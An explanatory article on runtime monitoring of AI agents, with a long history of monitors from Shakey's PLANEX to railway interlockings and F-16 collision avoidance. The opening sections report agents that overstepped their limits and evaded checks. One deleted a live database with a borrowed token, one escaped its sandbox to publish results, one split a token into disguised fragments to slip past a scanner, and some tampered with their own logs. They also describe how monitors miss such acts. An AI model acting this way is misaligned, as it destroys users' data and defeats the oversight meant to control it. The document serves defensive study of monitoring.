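# Continuous Runtime Monitoring for Unwanted Behaviour in AI Systems

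## What runtime monitoring is and why it assumes errors

Runtime monitoring uses a separate process, called a monitor, to observe a system while it runs. The monitor checks whether the system's behaviour is acceptable and raises an alarm or steps in when it is not. Programmers built such checks into robots and expert systems decades ago. Most current interest is in monitoring agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser.

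Before release, testers put a system through a set of situations they have chosen and use the results to decide whether to release it. A runtime monitor checks the system in whatever situations arise, with real files and real users, for as long as it runs. "Runtime" means any time the system is running, so a company can also monitor a model that it is still training. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses "monitoring" more broadly, for any measurement of an AI system once it is in at least partial working operation. Runtime monitoring here means only a standing check on particular acts.

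Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a test copy of a company's database and tells it not to touch the live one. Partway through, the test server rejects the agent's password. The agent searches the configuration files and finds an access token that somebody left there for another job. It uses the token, which opens the live database, to send a delete command.

Something close to this happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Techzine, a coding agent working in a test environment hit a problem with its credentials and used a token that was meant for a narrow purpose but had broad permissions. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that one call then deleted the live database and its backups. The agent had a written instruction against doing this, as did a tool from the company Replit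 that wiped a live database during a freeze on code changes in 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

### Why testing leaves errors behind

To catch the database failure in advance, a tester would have had to think of that token, in that file, with those rights. There are too many possible combinations to test them all. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, gives this as one reason to check at run time: a monitor has to deal only with the inputs that arrive, while an advance check would have to cover every possible input. Onnes also points out that what counts as good behaviour depends on where a system is used. A program that recommends treatments may learn from the records of several hospitals but still have to follow the protocols of the one that installs it, and its general scores are little evidence of whether it does.

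Agents widen the gap. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers, lists the assumptions of classical software testing that agents break. The same starting point can lead to different sequences of actions. Failures often come from interactions between the planner, memory, tools and users, so a system can fail even when each component works. Behaviour can also drift after release as memory and workflows change. Rao and colleagues add that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently when they are not.

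OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one run of a model that the company had built to work alone for long periods. Staff told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions, which called for a public post on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the software enclosure that was supposed to cut it off from outside, and then published the results. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such behaviour, and the company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

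The real fault in the database case arguably lies with whoever left the token accessible, and tighter permissions would have stopped the agent without any monitor. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* draws the sound lesson from PocketOS that barriers in the system should enforce limits, because an agent can disregard instructions. But people also set up the barriers, and they make mistakes, as the over-powerful token shows. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as one of several layers, so that when one fails another can prevent or limit the harm. The monitoring layer exists to catch errors that get past the others.

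### The parts of a monitor

A monitor has six parts: a signal, a specification, a detector, an alert, a response and a stored record.

The signal is the material that the monitor reads. For a language-model agent, much of the available material is in the transcript, the full record of a session's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results.

| Signal | What it contains | What it would show in the database case |
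|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The messages and files that the agent hands to its user | A report that the repair is finished, perhaps with no mention of the borrowed token |
| Tool calls | The commands that the agent issues | The failed login, the search through configuration files, the delete command |
| Chain of thought | The text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts | Possibly a plan to look for another token, before any search begins |
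| Activations | The numbers that the neural network computes internally while it processes text | A raised score from a probe, a small classifier that reads activations for one kind of behaviour |
| Network logs | Connections that other machines record | A connection to the live database under a token that belongs to another job |

Giving a monitor more information can make it less accurate. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a monitor that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose because a persuasive agent could talk the monitor into a bad decision ("this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier"). It removed the results of tool calls because they can contain hidden hostile instructions. When the engineers put both back, the monitor did worse on their test set of overreaching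 actions. When they left only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In the database case, a monitor of this design would not see the server's refusal and would have to rely on what the agent did next.

The specification defines the acceptable behaviour that the monitor checks for. It can be a formal rule, such as a ban on delete commands to one address, or written guidance about staying within what the user authorised. The choice of specification determines which of the agent's actions counts as the first violation. Under the ban, it is the agent's last command. Anthropic's default list has more than twenty rules, and one of them covers scanning stored credentials for usable tokens, so under that list the first violation is the agent's earlier search.

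The detector compares the signal with the specification. It can be a fixed rule, a probe or a second language model. Designers often link several into a cascade, in which a first stage that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to later stages that use more. A detector that judges each action separately can miss misbehaviour, because coding agents routinely do things like read configuration files. The order of the actions is more revealing. Chetan Arora, who works on software security at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitor should treat "was denied access, then tried a different way again" as a red flag. In a clearer case at OpenAI, a scanner blocked an agent for sending an authentication token. The agent then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them later, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. OpenAI now has a monitor that reads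 the entire sequence of actions.

The alert reports the finding to a person or another program. In the database case it would name the session, the failed login and the origin of the second token, and grade the severity. The response is the action that follows. The monitor may refuse the command, pause the session or withdraw the agent's access. Anthropic's monitor sends a refusal back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and calls in the user. Stopping a system can require separate infrastructure. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central service at OpenAI that only authorises or ends research jobs. If the service goes down, every request for model output fails, so that agents do not keep running unsupervised.

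The stored record lets people reconstruct the event and turn it into a new test. It has to be kept where the agent can't access it. Arora noted that about one in five agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own activity in one investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems. The volume of data is also a difficulty. OpenAI's review of recent incidents involves 50 petabytes and costs more than $500,000 a day.

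The monitoring has to sit outside the agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains why, drawing on work on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Training pushes the main agent to finish the task, so it may treat a permission check as another obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

### Before the act or after it

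Synchronous monitoring checks an action before it takes effect, while asynchronous monitoring reviews it afterwards. A synchronous monitor holds an unwanted delete command for review and, if it classifies the command correctly, stops it from reaching the database. With asynchronous monitoring, the command runs immediately and the review follows, perhaps seconds later or after the session has ended.

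A synchronous check delays every action it covers, including harmless ones, and a coding agent makes hundreds of tool calls in a session. Apollo Research reports that *Watcher*, its monitor for coding agents, decides on most safe actions in under two seconds and adds 1–5% delay overall. Another way to reduce the delay is to check fewer actions. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven; the agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. But if the configuration files are inside the sandbox, nobody reviews the agent's search for a token, and the first action reviewed is the call to the live database.

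Asynchronous review doesn't delay the AI system's work and leaves time to examine the whole transcript. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported that early in 2026 OpenAI was reviewing its coding agents' sessions after they ended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a later, faster scheme, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are to pause the activity.

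Whether that is fast enough depends on the harm. A 30-minute alert could have caught the agent that needed an hour to get out of its sandbox, though only just if the staff had used their full half hour. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so no review after the fact could have prevented it, and the company suffered a 30-hour outage. Late discovery still has some value when people can undo the damage. Once involved, the cloud provider restored the PocketOS data in about an hour from separate backups, but nobody can make a leaked customer list secret again. The case for synchronous checks is therefore strongest where an act is both quick and irreversible, while slower review suits patterns that only show over many steps.

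### How to describe a monitor's performance

When the company in the example runs its monitor over all its coding agents, prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly unwanted, whether or not the monitor flags them. Recall is the share of those unwanted cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags by mistake, such as an engineer's deliberate clean-up of old rows in the live database. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly unwanted, and it most directly affects the person reading the alerts. When prevalence is very low, precision can be poor even if recall is very high and the false positive rate is very low.

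Reducing a monitor's false positives tends to reduce its recall as well. Anthropic's monitor has a quick first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. The first stage alone would block 8.5% of acceptable actions and miss 6.6% of overreaching ones. Users get the monitor with both stages, which blocks only 0.4% of acceptable actions but misses 17% of overreaching ones. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

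Two more measures, coverage and time to response, capture problems that a good detector cannot fix. Coverage is the share of a system's activity that the monitor sees. High recall on monitored sessions does not help catch unwanted behaviour in unmonitored ones, and until the summer of 2026 OpenAI did not monitor every training and evaluation run in which its models used tools. Time to response is the delay between an unwanted act and an intervention by a person or an automated system, including the minutes an alert waits for a person to read it.

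The Indian Express reports four ways, listed by the research organisation METR, that a monitor reviewing each action can fail. An unwanted action may fall outside the monitoring criteria, never reach the monitor, evade detection, or be wrongly cleared by a human reviewer. Better detectors help mainly with actions that evade detection. Gaps in the monitoring criteria are faults in the specification and are probably the hardest of the four to repair.

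### When nobody has stated the limits

Onnes defines monitoring as comparing observed behaviour with intended behaviour. On this account, the monitor flags departures from the "prescriptions" people have given it and does not itself decide what is good. If those prescriptions are missing or mistaken, even a flawless detector will enforce the wrong thing.

Somebody has to specify what the agents may do, because a monitor that learns the prescriptions from data can get them wrong. Anomaly detection, the method behind many fraud alarms, learns in roughly this way, by building a model of normal behaviour and flagging what is unusual. Onnes objects that normal behaviour and intended behaviour are different things. If the company's agents hunt for spare tokens every day, a monitor that has learned from their records will treat the hunt as routine, and it may well flag the engineer's authorised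 clean-up because clean-ups are rare.

Organisations often deploy agents without stating how much authority the agents have, and end up checking them against an unwritten sense of good behaviour. Arora uses the term "delegated-autonomy boundary" for the point at which an agent exceeds the authority that people have given it, and argues that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". The boundary can also go out of date. An agent gains access to more tools, one at a time, no single addition looks like an incident, and nobody asks whether the original task still justifies the agent's powers.

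The user in the database case stated a limit, but it was ambiguous and incomplete. "Do not touch the live database" may or may not forbid reading from it, and it does not cover other people's tokens. The server's refusal might have been a deliberate limit or the result of a mistyped password, and a human colleague would probably have asked. Arora's remedy, to write the rules down, would easily settle some of this, since a list of forbidden addresses is not hard to draw up. It would not settle everything, because aims such as "use tools safely" are, as Mirto and colleagues put it, partial and dependent on context.

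Anthropic's experience suggests that a monitor can still make mistakes when its rules are clearly written. Its monitor is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In most of the misses that its engineers examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR", the monitor took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The engineers tried rewording the monitor's instructions, but every change they tried did more harm than good.

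Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", actions such as sending secrets to an outside address that the monitor should now refuse even if the user asks for them. A user who still wants the action has to switch the monitor off or run the command by hand. This works for actions that hardly anyone needs an agent to perform. But deleting rows from a live database is a normal part of many people's jobs, so the monitor still has to infer what the user meant in such cases.

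## How symbolic AI programs and robots checked their own work

A monitor for a coding agent often has to infer what the user meant. This was less of a problem in symbolic AI, which works with explicit statements and hand-written rules, because its programs already contained a formal statement of the goal, the available actions and the intended effect of each action. From about 1970, engineers used such statements to check robots, railway signals and a spacecraft during operation.

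### Shakey and the triangle table

Shakey was a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1966 to 1972. It had a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes, and a computer controlled it by radio. The computer kept a model of the robot's surroundings as a set of logical statements, for example that a certain box was in a certain room. A planning program called STRIPS used the model to find a sequence of actions that would complete a task. A second program, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it carried out those actions.

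*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) gives three reasons for supervising the robot: an action may not have the expected effect, the sensors may be wrong, and small mechanical inaccuracies may throw the robot off. Making a new plan after every action would deal with much of this, but *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) rejected that because it would take too much computation. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson wanted a program that would skip steps that had become unnecessary, repeat steps that had failed, and return to the planner only as a last resort.

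PLANEX relies on how STRIPS describes actions. Each description lists the conditions that must hold before the action, the statements the action should make true and those it should make false. From these lists the system can work out where each condition in the plan comes from, and it stores this information in a triangle table.

Suppose Shakey has to move a box into the next room. With the actions that Fikes and colleagues define, this takes three steps, and a slightly simplified triangle table looks like this:

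| Needed for | True from the start | Supplied by step 1 | Supplied by step 2 | Supplied by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: go to the box | Robot and box are in the first room | | | |
| Step 2: push the box to the door | Box is pushable and in the first room; door leads to the second room | Robot is next to the box | | |
| Step 3: push the box through the door | Box is pushable and in the first room; door leads to the second room; door is open | | Robot is next to the box; box is next to the door | |
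| Goal | | | | Box is in the second room |

To check whether the robot can continue from a given step, PLANEX reads the cells in that step's row and every row below it that lie to the left of the step's own column. Fikes and colleagues call this block a kernel. It contains every condition that the rest of the plan needs but will not bring about itself. The kernel for step 2 requires the robot to be next to the box and the door to be open, although the door only matters at step 3. It does not require the box to be next to the door, because step 2 should bring that about.

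After each action, PLANEX tests the kernels in reverse order, starting from the goal, and runs the step that belongs to the first kernel whose conditions all hold. If the box slips off the bar during step 2 and Shakey rolls on without it, the goal kernel fails because the box is not in the second room. The kernel for step 3 fails because the box is not next to the door, and the kernel for step 2 fails because the robot has lost contact with the box. The kernel for step 1 holds because the robot and the box are both still in the first room and the door is open, so Shakey goes back to the box and tries again.

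PLANEX's response depends on what happened. If the push had only stopped short, with the bar still touching the box, the kernel for step 2 would have held and Shakey would have gone on pushing. If a passer-by had carried the box into the next room, PLANEX would have found the goal satisfied and stopped. If somebody had shut the door, no kernel would have held, and PLANEX would have gone back to the planner at once, before Shakey pushed the box all the way to the closed door.

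### What happened when Shakey's model was wrong

PLANEX compares the table with the statements in the model and has no direct access to the room. If the box slips and nothing updates the model, PLANEX continues as if the push had worked. The routines that drive the individual actions therefore have to detect the failure and correct the model.

Fikes works through a scenario of this kind, in which the robot has to push three boxes together and its model contains three mistakes. On its way to the first box, Shakey bumps into a box missing from the model. The driving routine backs off, takes a picture and adds the new box, and PLANEX runs the same step again. This time the robot reaches its target position but touches nothing, because the model has the first box in the wrong place. Another picture shows that the box is already next to the second one, so PLANEX skips the push. Then a door listed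 as open in the model turns out to be closed. No kernel holds, so STRIPS plans a detour through a third room that leads back to the last step of the original plan.

Fikes anticipated this scenario, and Shakey later did something similar on film. According to Fikes and colleagues, the robot was crossing one room to reach another when it found a box in front of the door it needed. By then PLANEX used generalised plans, which have blanks in place of the names of particular rooms and doors. It filled in the blanks differently and sent Shakey through a fourth room without any new planning.

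*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's plan for the experiment, which shows how much help the robot had. The researchers meant to put the box in the one room whose contents the model listed as unknown, and this listing made Shakey take pictures there before moving. In any other room, it might well have had to find the box by bumping into it. The vision routine would also assume that the new box was pushable, "perhaps optimistically". The software did, however, track uncertainty about the robot's position. Every movement increased an estimate of the error in its recorded position, and when the estimate passed a set limit, Shakey photographed a landmark such as a doorjamb and corrected the record.

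Checking took extra computation even in this small world. To test a kernel, a theorem-proving program had to derive the kernel's conditions from the model, so Fikes designed the search to avoid proving any statement twice. Preparing the generalised table took one of the roughly three minutes the system needed to produce a four-step plan, and under two of the 14 minutes it needed for a seven-step plan.

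PLANEX also had gaps that better sensors would not have closed. It ran only between actions, so an action that was going wrong could continue until its own routine ended. Nilsson (1985), in *Triangle Tables*, later proposed extending the tables into a robot programming language that could handle concurrent actions. The published algorithm also puts no limit on repetition. If an action keeps failing without changing the model, the same kernel still holds and PLANEX orders the action again. A kernel describes a single moment, so it can't express a rule such as stopping after three attempts. Engineers later used temporal logic for rules about sequences of events. Fikes and colleagues recognised a related problem, an action that consistently fails to have its listed effect, but said they had no algorithm for learning from it.

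All this shows that the mechanism can work, but the experiments provide very little evidence of how reliably it works. The paper does not count the failures that PLANEX caught or missed. The test area had seven rooms and eight doors, and about 160 statements were enough to describe it. Nilsson's collection describes the robot's first surroundings as "real, but contrived", with plainly painted boxes and lighting that almost eliminated shadows. Looking back, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called the robot, its environment and its tasks "quite simple by today's standards".

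### Elektra's safety bag

PLANEX monitors only progress towards a goal. Nilsson's collection explains that the system is designed to ignore statements that the plan does not depend on, so that there is less to check. If Shakey had damaged a box that played no part in the plan, no kernel would have changed. An executor of this type would not have flagged the coding agent's deletion of the live database, as long as the repair of the test copy could still go ahead.

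Railway signalling needs a monitor that concentrates on preventing harm. An interlocking prevents a signaller from setting routes on which trains could collide. In Elektra, an Austrian electronic interlocking, the main program works out which points to move and which signals to clear. A separate program called the safety bag checks these commands before they take effect. Peter Klein described it in 1991 as an expert system, meaning a program whose knowledge consists largely of hand-written if-then rules. The designers of an early prototype expected to need 100 to 200 rules. A rule might, for example, forbid clearing a signal while a train occupies the track beyond it. If the main program issued that command, the safety bag would block it and the signal would stay red.

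The safety bag doesn't have to find a good route or keep the trains on time, so it can be simpler than the program it checks. *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995) describes the arrangement as two channels based on design diversity. Two programs with different designs are less likely to contain the same mistake, but diversity offers less protection against bad information that reaches both. If a track sensor reports that an occupied section is empty, both may approve the same fatal command. To handle physical faults, Elektra runs components in triplicate and brings a failed one back while the system keeps working.

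Alcatel Austria began developing Elektra in 1985 and put the first system into operation in 1989. By 1995 about 15 were in use, with more on the way. Unlike PLANEX, Elektra's safety bag did years of routine work. But the number of installations is weak evidence of how well the safety bag works. If the main program rarely issues dangerous commands, a checker that could not catch them would have much the same record. Estimating the safety bag's recall would require counting the dangerous commands that the main program issued.

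Elektra's task also suited this kind of monitor unusually well. Points and signals have only a few positions, and railways have long had written rules about which combinations are dangerous. A wrong refusal does little harm, since the train is only delayed at a red signal. Recovery blocks and Simplex, two designs from safety-critical computing, likewise depend on a check separate from the main program.

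### Livingstone and the fault it could not see

Far from Earth, a monitor that only blocks commands is of limited use, because the spacecraft also needs software that can diagnose faults and work around them. NASA tried this with Remote Agent, which ran on the probe Deep Space 1 between 17 and 21 May 1999. *Remote Agent Experiment Validation*, NASA's report on the flight, describes a system that could work from a general goal and recover from faults on its own. One part planned, another issued commands, and a third, called Livingstone, diagnosed faults.

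Livingstone used model-based diagnosis. Its model covered each component in each of its possible modes, such as open, closed or stuck for a valve. The program predicted what the sensors would show if every component were in the mode it should be in, and compared this with the actual readings. If they conflicted, it looked for the most probable combination of modes that would explain the readings.

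Suppose the spacecraft commands a fuel valve to open, but the pressure sensor behind it still reads zero. Either the valve is stuck or the sensor is broken. If a valve sticks once in 1,000 commands and a sensor is broken one time in 100 (both figures are invented), the broken sensor is ten times as likely. Now suppose a second sensor detects no thrust from the engine. A stuck valve would explain both readings, and its probability is still 1 in 1,000. The probability that both sensors are broken is 1 in 10,000 if they fail independently, so the stuck valve is now ten times as likely. A program that reasons this way can identify a fault in a part that has no sensor of its own, as long as the fault affects something another sensor measures.

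To test Remote Agent in flight, engineers fed it false data that imitated failures. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) reports that Remote Agent resolved a simulated instrument failure during its first day. Later that week the engineers simulated three more failures: a failed electronics unit, a sensor giving false information and a thruster stuck off. Remote Agent reactivated the unit, ignored the sensor and switched to a steering method that did not need the thruster. JPL announced the overall result in 1999 under the title *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*.

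Four successes out of four are encouraging but prove little about faults in general. A system that could handle only half of all faults would still get all four right one time in 16. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests, because the engineers chose the faults in advance instead of sampling them at random. Little more evidence followed. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* describes a more powerful version of Livingstone on the satellite Earth Observing-1. NASA officials reported encouraging results, but the faults were again simulated.

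The real fault in the experiment was in Remote Agent's own software. The experiment started at 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. SpaceDaily reports that the ground team detected an anomaly at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, and the first sign was that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine when they expected it to. The part of the software that issues commands had stopped, although other parts were still running. The cause was a deadlock, in which parallel processes wait for each other and none can continue.

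Early in the project, a team had looked for this kind of error by checking some of the software with a model checker, a program that systematically explores the different orders in which parallel processes can run. The team found five errors that the developers acknowledged testing would not have revealed, but the software still went into space with a deadlock in it.

Livingstone did not diagnose the deadlock because its model described the spacecraft's hardware. In the terms used for monitors of agents, the fault was outside its coverage. The deadlock was also hard to see from outside, because a program that has stopped issuing commands looks the same as one that has no command to issue. An observer can tell them apart only when a command is due, and only by knowing that it is due. A simple check that the software was still active might also have missed the problem, because parts of it were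 still running.

The engineers restarted the experiment and finished it that week. Ron Garret, a programmer who had worked on Remote Agent, was still unhappy about the consequences more than a decade later. In his talk *The Remote Agent Experiment*, Garret (2012) called the experiment "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster". No other interplanetary spacecraft had operated under fully autonomous control by the time of that talk.

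### Watching the reasoner

Catching a fault like the deadlock requires something that watches the reasoning program itself. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had described such a watcher in the 1980s in *B-Brains*, a short section of *The Society of Mind*. He divides a mind into an A-brain, which senses the outside world and acts on it, and a B-brain, which senses and influences only the A-brain.

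Minsky lists some problems that a B-brain might learn to recognise. If A seems to be repeating itself, B makes it stop and do something else. If A is confused, B inhibits the confused activity, and if A is lost in detail, B moves it to a higher-level view. The idea is attractive because B could spot some of these problems without understanding the task. For example, a very simple B-brain could have detected that PLANEX was ordering the same failed action for the tenth time.

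Other items on the list are harder. B is also supposed to make A remember when it "does something B considers good", which requires a specification of what counts as good. A B-brain that sees only A's activity also couldn't always tell a useful action from a disastrous one. For example, deleting rows from a test database may look almost identical, from inside A, to deleting them from a live one. Minsky proposed the design in *B-Brains* but reported no test of it there.

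Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis built related systems. Their 2005 paper, *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, addresses brittleness, the tendency of AI systems to fail when conditions differ from those their designers expected. Their remedy is the metacognitive loop, in which a system notes an anomaly, assesses it and guides a response into place.

For example, a program may learn by trial and error to reach a reward in one corner of a maze, after which the experimenters move the reward. An ordinary learner may keep going to the old corner for a long time while it slowly adjusts. A learner with the loop records how much reward it usually gets. It notes when the reward falls below that level, assesses whether the drop is bad luck or a lasting change, and guides the response, perhaps by exploring more or by relearning from scratch.

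*The metacognitive loop I*, a follow-up paper from 2006, reports several experiments in which the loop helped learners of roughly this kind cope better with such changes. These results give the loop experimental support that Minsky's proposal lacked, but they come from the loop's own developers, who introduced the disturbances themselves. Sudden changes are probably the easiest to detect. If conditions change slowly, the system's expectations may shift with them, and it may never raise an alarm.

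Each new kind of task also seems to need its own list of possible anomalies and remedies. *Toward Domain Neutral Human Level Metacognition* tries to avoid this with three catalogues, broadly of symptoms, causes and responses, that are meant to apply in any field. A strange reading would first match a general symptom, such as a missed expectation, and then lead to a general type of cause and a general type of response. The paper applies the catalogues to a simulated autonomous vehicle, but it would take trials in very different settings to show that they are general.

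The metacognitive loop also sits inside the system it monitors, and its purpose is to keep that system working. This makes it a doubtful model for controlling an agent that may keep trying to finish its task after being blocked. When the test server rejected the coding agent's password, a metacognitive loop could have worked as designed by noting the failed login, assessing the credentials as faulty and guiding the agent towards another way in. PLANEX has the same weakness. It would treat a door locked on purpose like one blocked by a box, and send the robot through another room.

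## Independent checkers in safety-critical computer systems

PLANEX and the metacognitive loop are designed to keep a system moving towards its goal. The engineers who put computers into aircraft and railway signals worried instead that the program itself might be wrong, and that nobody would find out until it ran. *Fault-Tolerant Software* (Hecht, 1979) attributes the interest in fault tolerance to the fact that neither formal proof nor exhaustive testing could fully verify programs whose failure would be especially serious.

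*An Introduction to Dependability* (Patterson, 2002) defines the relevant terms. A fault is a defect in a component, and it stays latent until something activates it. A failure occurs only when the fault affects the service that users receive. The over-powerful token at PocketOS, for example, was a latent fault until the agent used it. Designers of fault-tolerant systems assume that some faults will remain and try to stop them from becoming failures.

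### Recovery blocks and watchdog timers

Hardware engineers had long protected machines against worn-out parts by adding spares. A spare copy of a program doesn't help in the same way, because it contains the same mistakes as the original. The recovery block, which the computer scientist Brian Randell proposed in 1975, keeps a different program in reserve. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), a reprint of the original paper, gives the aim as coping with "residual design inadequacies" and not merely with hardware that occasionally malfunctions. The method has six steps:

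1. The system saves the current values of everything the program may change.
2. It runs the main version of the program.
3. It applies an acceptance test to the result.
4. If the result passes, the system discards the saved values and moves on.
5. If the result fails, the system restores the saved values, runs an alternative version and tests again.
6. If no version passes, the whole block has failed, and a larger block around it can restore its own saved values and try another way.

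An acceptance test for a program that sorts a list of numbers could check that the output is in order and has the same length and total as the input. This is much easier than sorting, so the test is less likely to contain a mistake than the program. But the test is incomplete, because it would accept 4, 4, 9 as the sorted version of 5, 3, 9. Hecht calls the acceptance test a critical feature of the method, and Avizienis, the main advocate of a rival method, points out that the test has to be specific to each service.

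Rolling back has limits too. The system can restore values in its own memory, but it can't unsend a message. If another program has already used the faulty result, that program has to roll back as well. The method would suit a coding agent's changes to files in its sandbox much better than the emails it sends.

A program that gets stuck in a loop never reaches its acceptance test. This failure can be caught by a watchdog timer, probably the simplest runtime monitor. The timer counts down towards zero, and a healthy program keeps resetting it. If the program stops, the counter reaches zero and the hardware restarts the computer or puts it into a safe state. The timer checks only that a signal arrives on time, so a program that produces wrong output will still pass if it keeps sending the signal. *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (Candea, Cutler and Fox, 2004) describes a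 check better suited to faults like the deadlock in Remote Agent, which left parts of the software running. Each component counts the work it has completed, and a count that does not change for a long time may indicate a failure.

### The Simplex architecture and the F-16

A recovery block checks a result after the program has produced it, which is too late for a program that steers a vehicle, because a collision can't be undone. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, therefore switches programs in advance. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. The complex controller runs while the system is in a state from which the simple one could still bring it to safety. When the system is close to leaving those states, the simple controller takes over.

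Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and its simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch controllers at least 42 metres from the wall. This calculation doesn't depend on how the complex controller works or why it hasn't braked. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's department, describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

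Sha also thought that how much the two controllers differ matters less than whether one component is simple and reliable enough to keep the critical functions going. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a presentation of Sha's paper of the same name, explains that splitting a development budget between diverse programs can make a system either more or less reliable.

Simplex needs a good model of how the system behaves and a fallback that works from anywhere inside the boundary. Software agents rarely have either. Still, a company could treat its database as recoverable while an intact backup exists somewhere the agent can't reach. Deleting rows would then leave the system inside the boundary, but deleting the last backup would take it outside.

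The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is similar to Simplex, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. Pilots can black out or lose their bearings in hard manoeuvres and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. Edwards AFB, a US air base involved in the testing, reports that the autopilot acts at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until clear of the terrain, though the pilot can override it.

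Waiting until the last instant to intervene reduces false positives, since fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. According to Air Combat Command, one design requirement is that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The true total may well be higher, because Lockheed Martin gives the same numbers on a page that describes a rollout planned for 2020 as still to come. DefenceTalk counts 34 US Air Force F-16 crashes of the kind the system is designed to prevent, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004. The individual saves are persuasive. In one, video from the cockpit display shows an F-16 diving with an unconscious student pilot until the system starts to level it.

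As with Elektra, a good service record does not establish the system's recall. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Checking that figure would require counting the equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, and judging the system as a whole would also require counting needless activations.

Auto-GCAS is also not yet installed on every F-16. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that Taiwan's older F-16s may not all have it until 2028, because their analogue flight controls make it hard to install. Taiwan's air force asked for faster installation after losing an aircraft on a night flight in January 2026. The system might not have saved that aircraft, since the pilot had reported a computer malfunction and was about to eject.

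The F-16 system has an unusually favourable task because its specification is short, the mapped terrain does not move, and pulling up is almost always the right response.

### Repairing faults quickly

Internet services have no equivalent of an aircraft pulling up, but most of their faults do less harm than a plane crash and last only until somebody fixes them. Around 2001, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford began to argue for putting more effort into repair. *Embracing Failure* (Brown and Patterson, 2001) starts from the premise that hardware, software and people will inevitably fail. *Recovery Oriented Computing*, a 2002 report by Patterson and colleagues, calls such faults "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved". In its data from internet sites, operator error was the leading cause of outages.

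The argument rests on the formula for availability, the share of time that a system is working:

Availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to repair. A system that fails once per 1,000 hours and takes 10 hours to repair has an availability of 1,000 / 1,010, or 99.0%.

| Mean time to failure | Mean time to repair | Availability | Downtime per year |
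|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 99.0% | 87 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 1 hour | 99.9% | 9 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 10 hours | 99.9% | 9 hours |

Repairing ten times faster is therefore worth as much as failing ten times less often. The faster repair is also easier to verify. Candea and colleagues point out that anyone can time a repair, but measuring the failure rate of modern hardware takes many years of operation.

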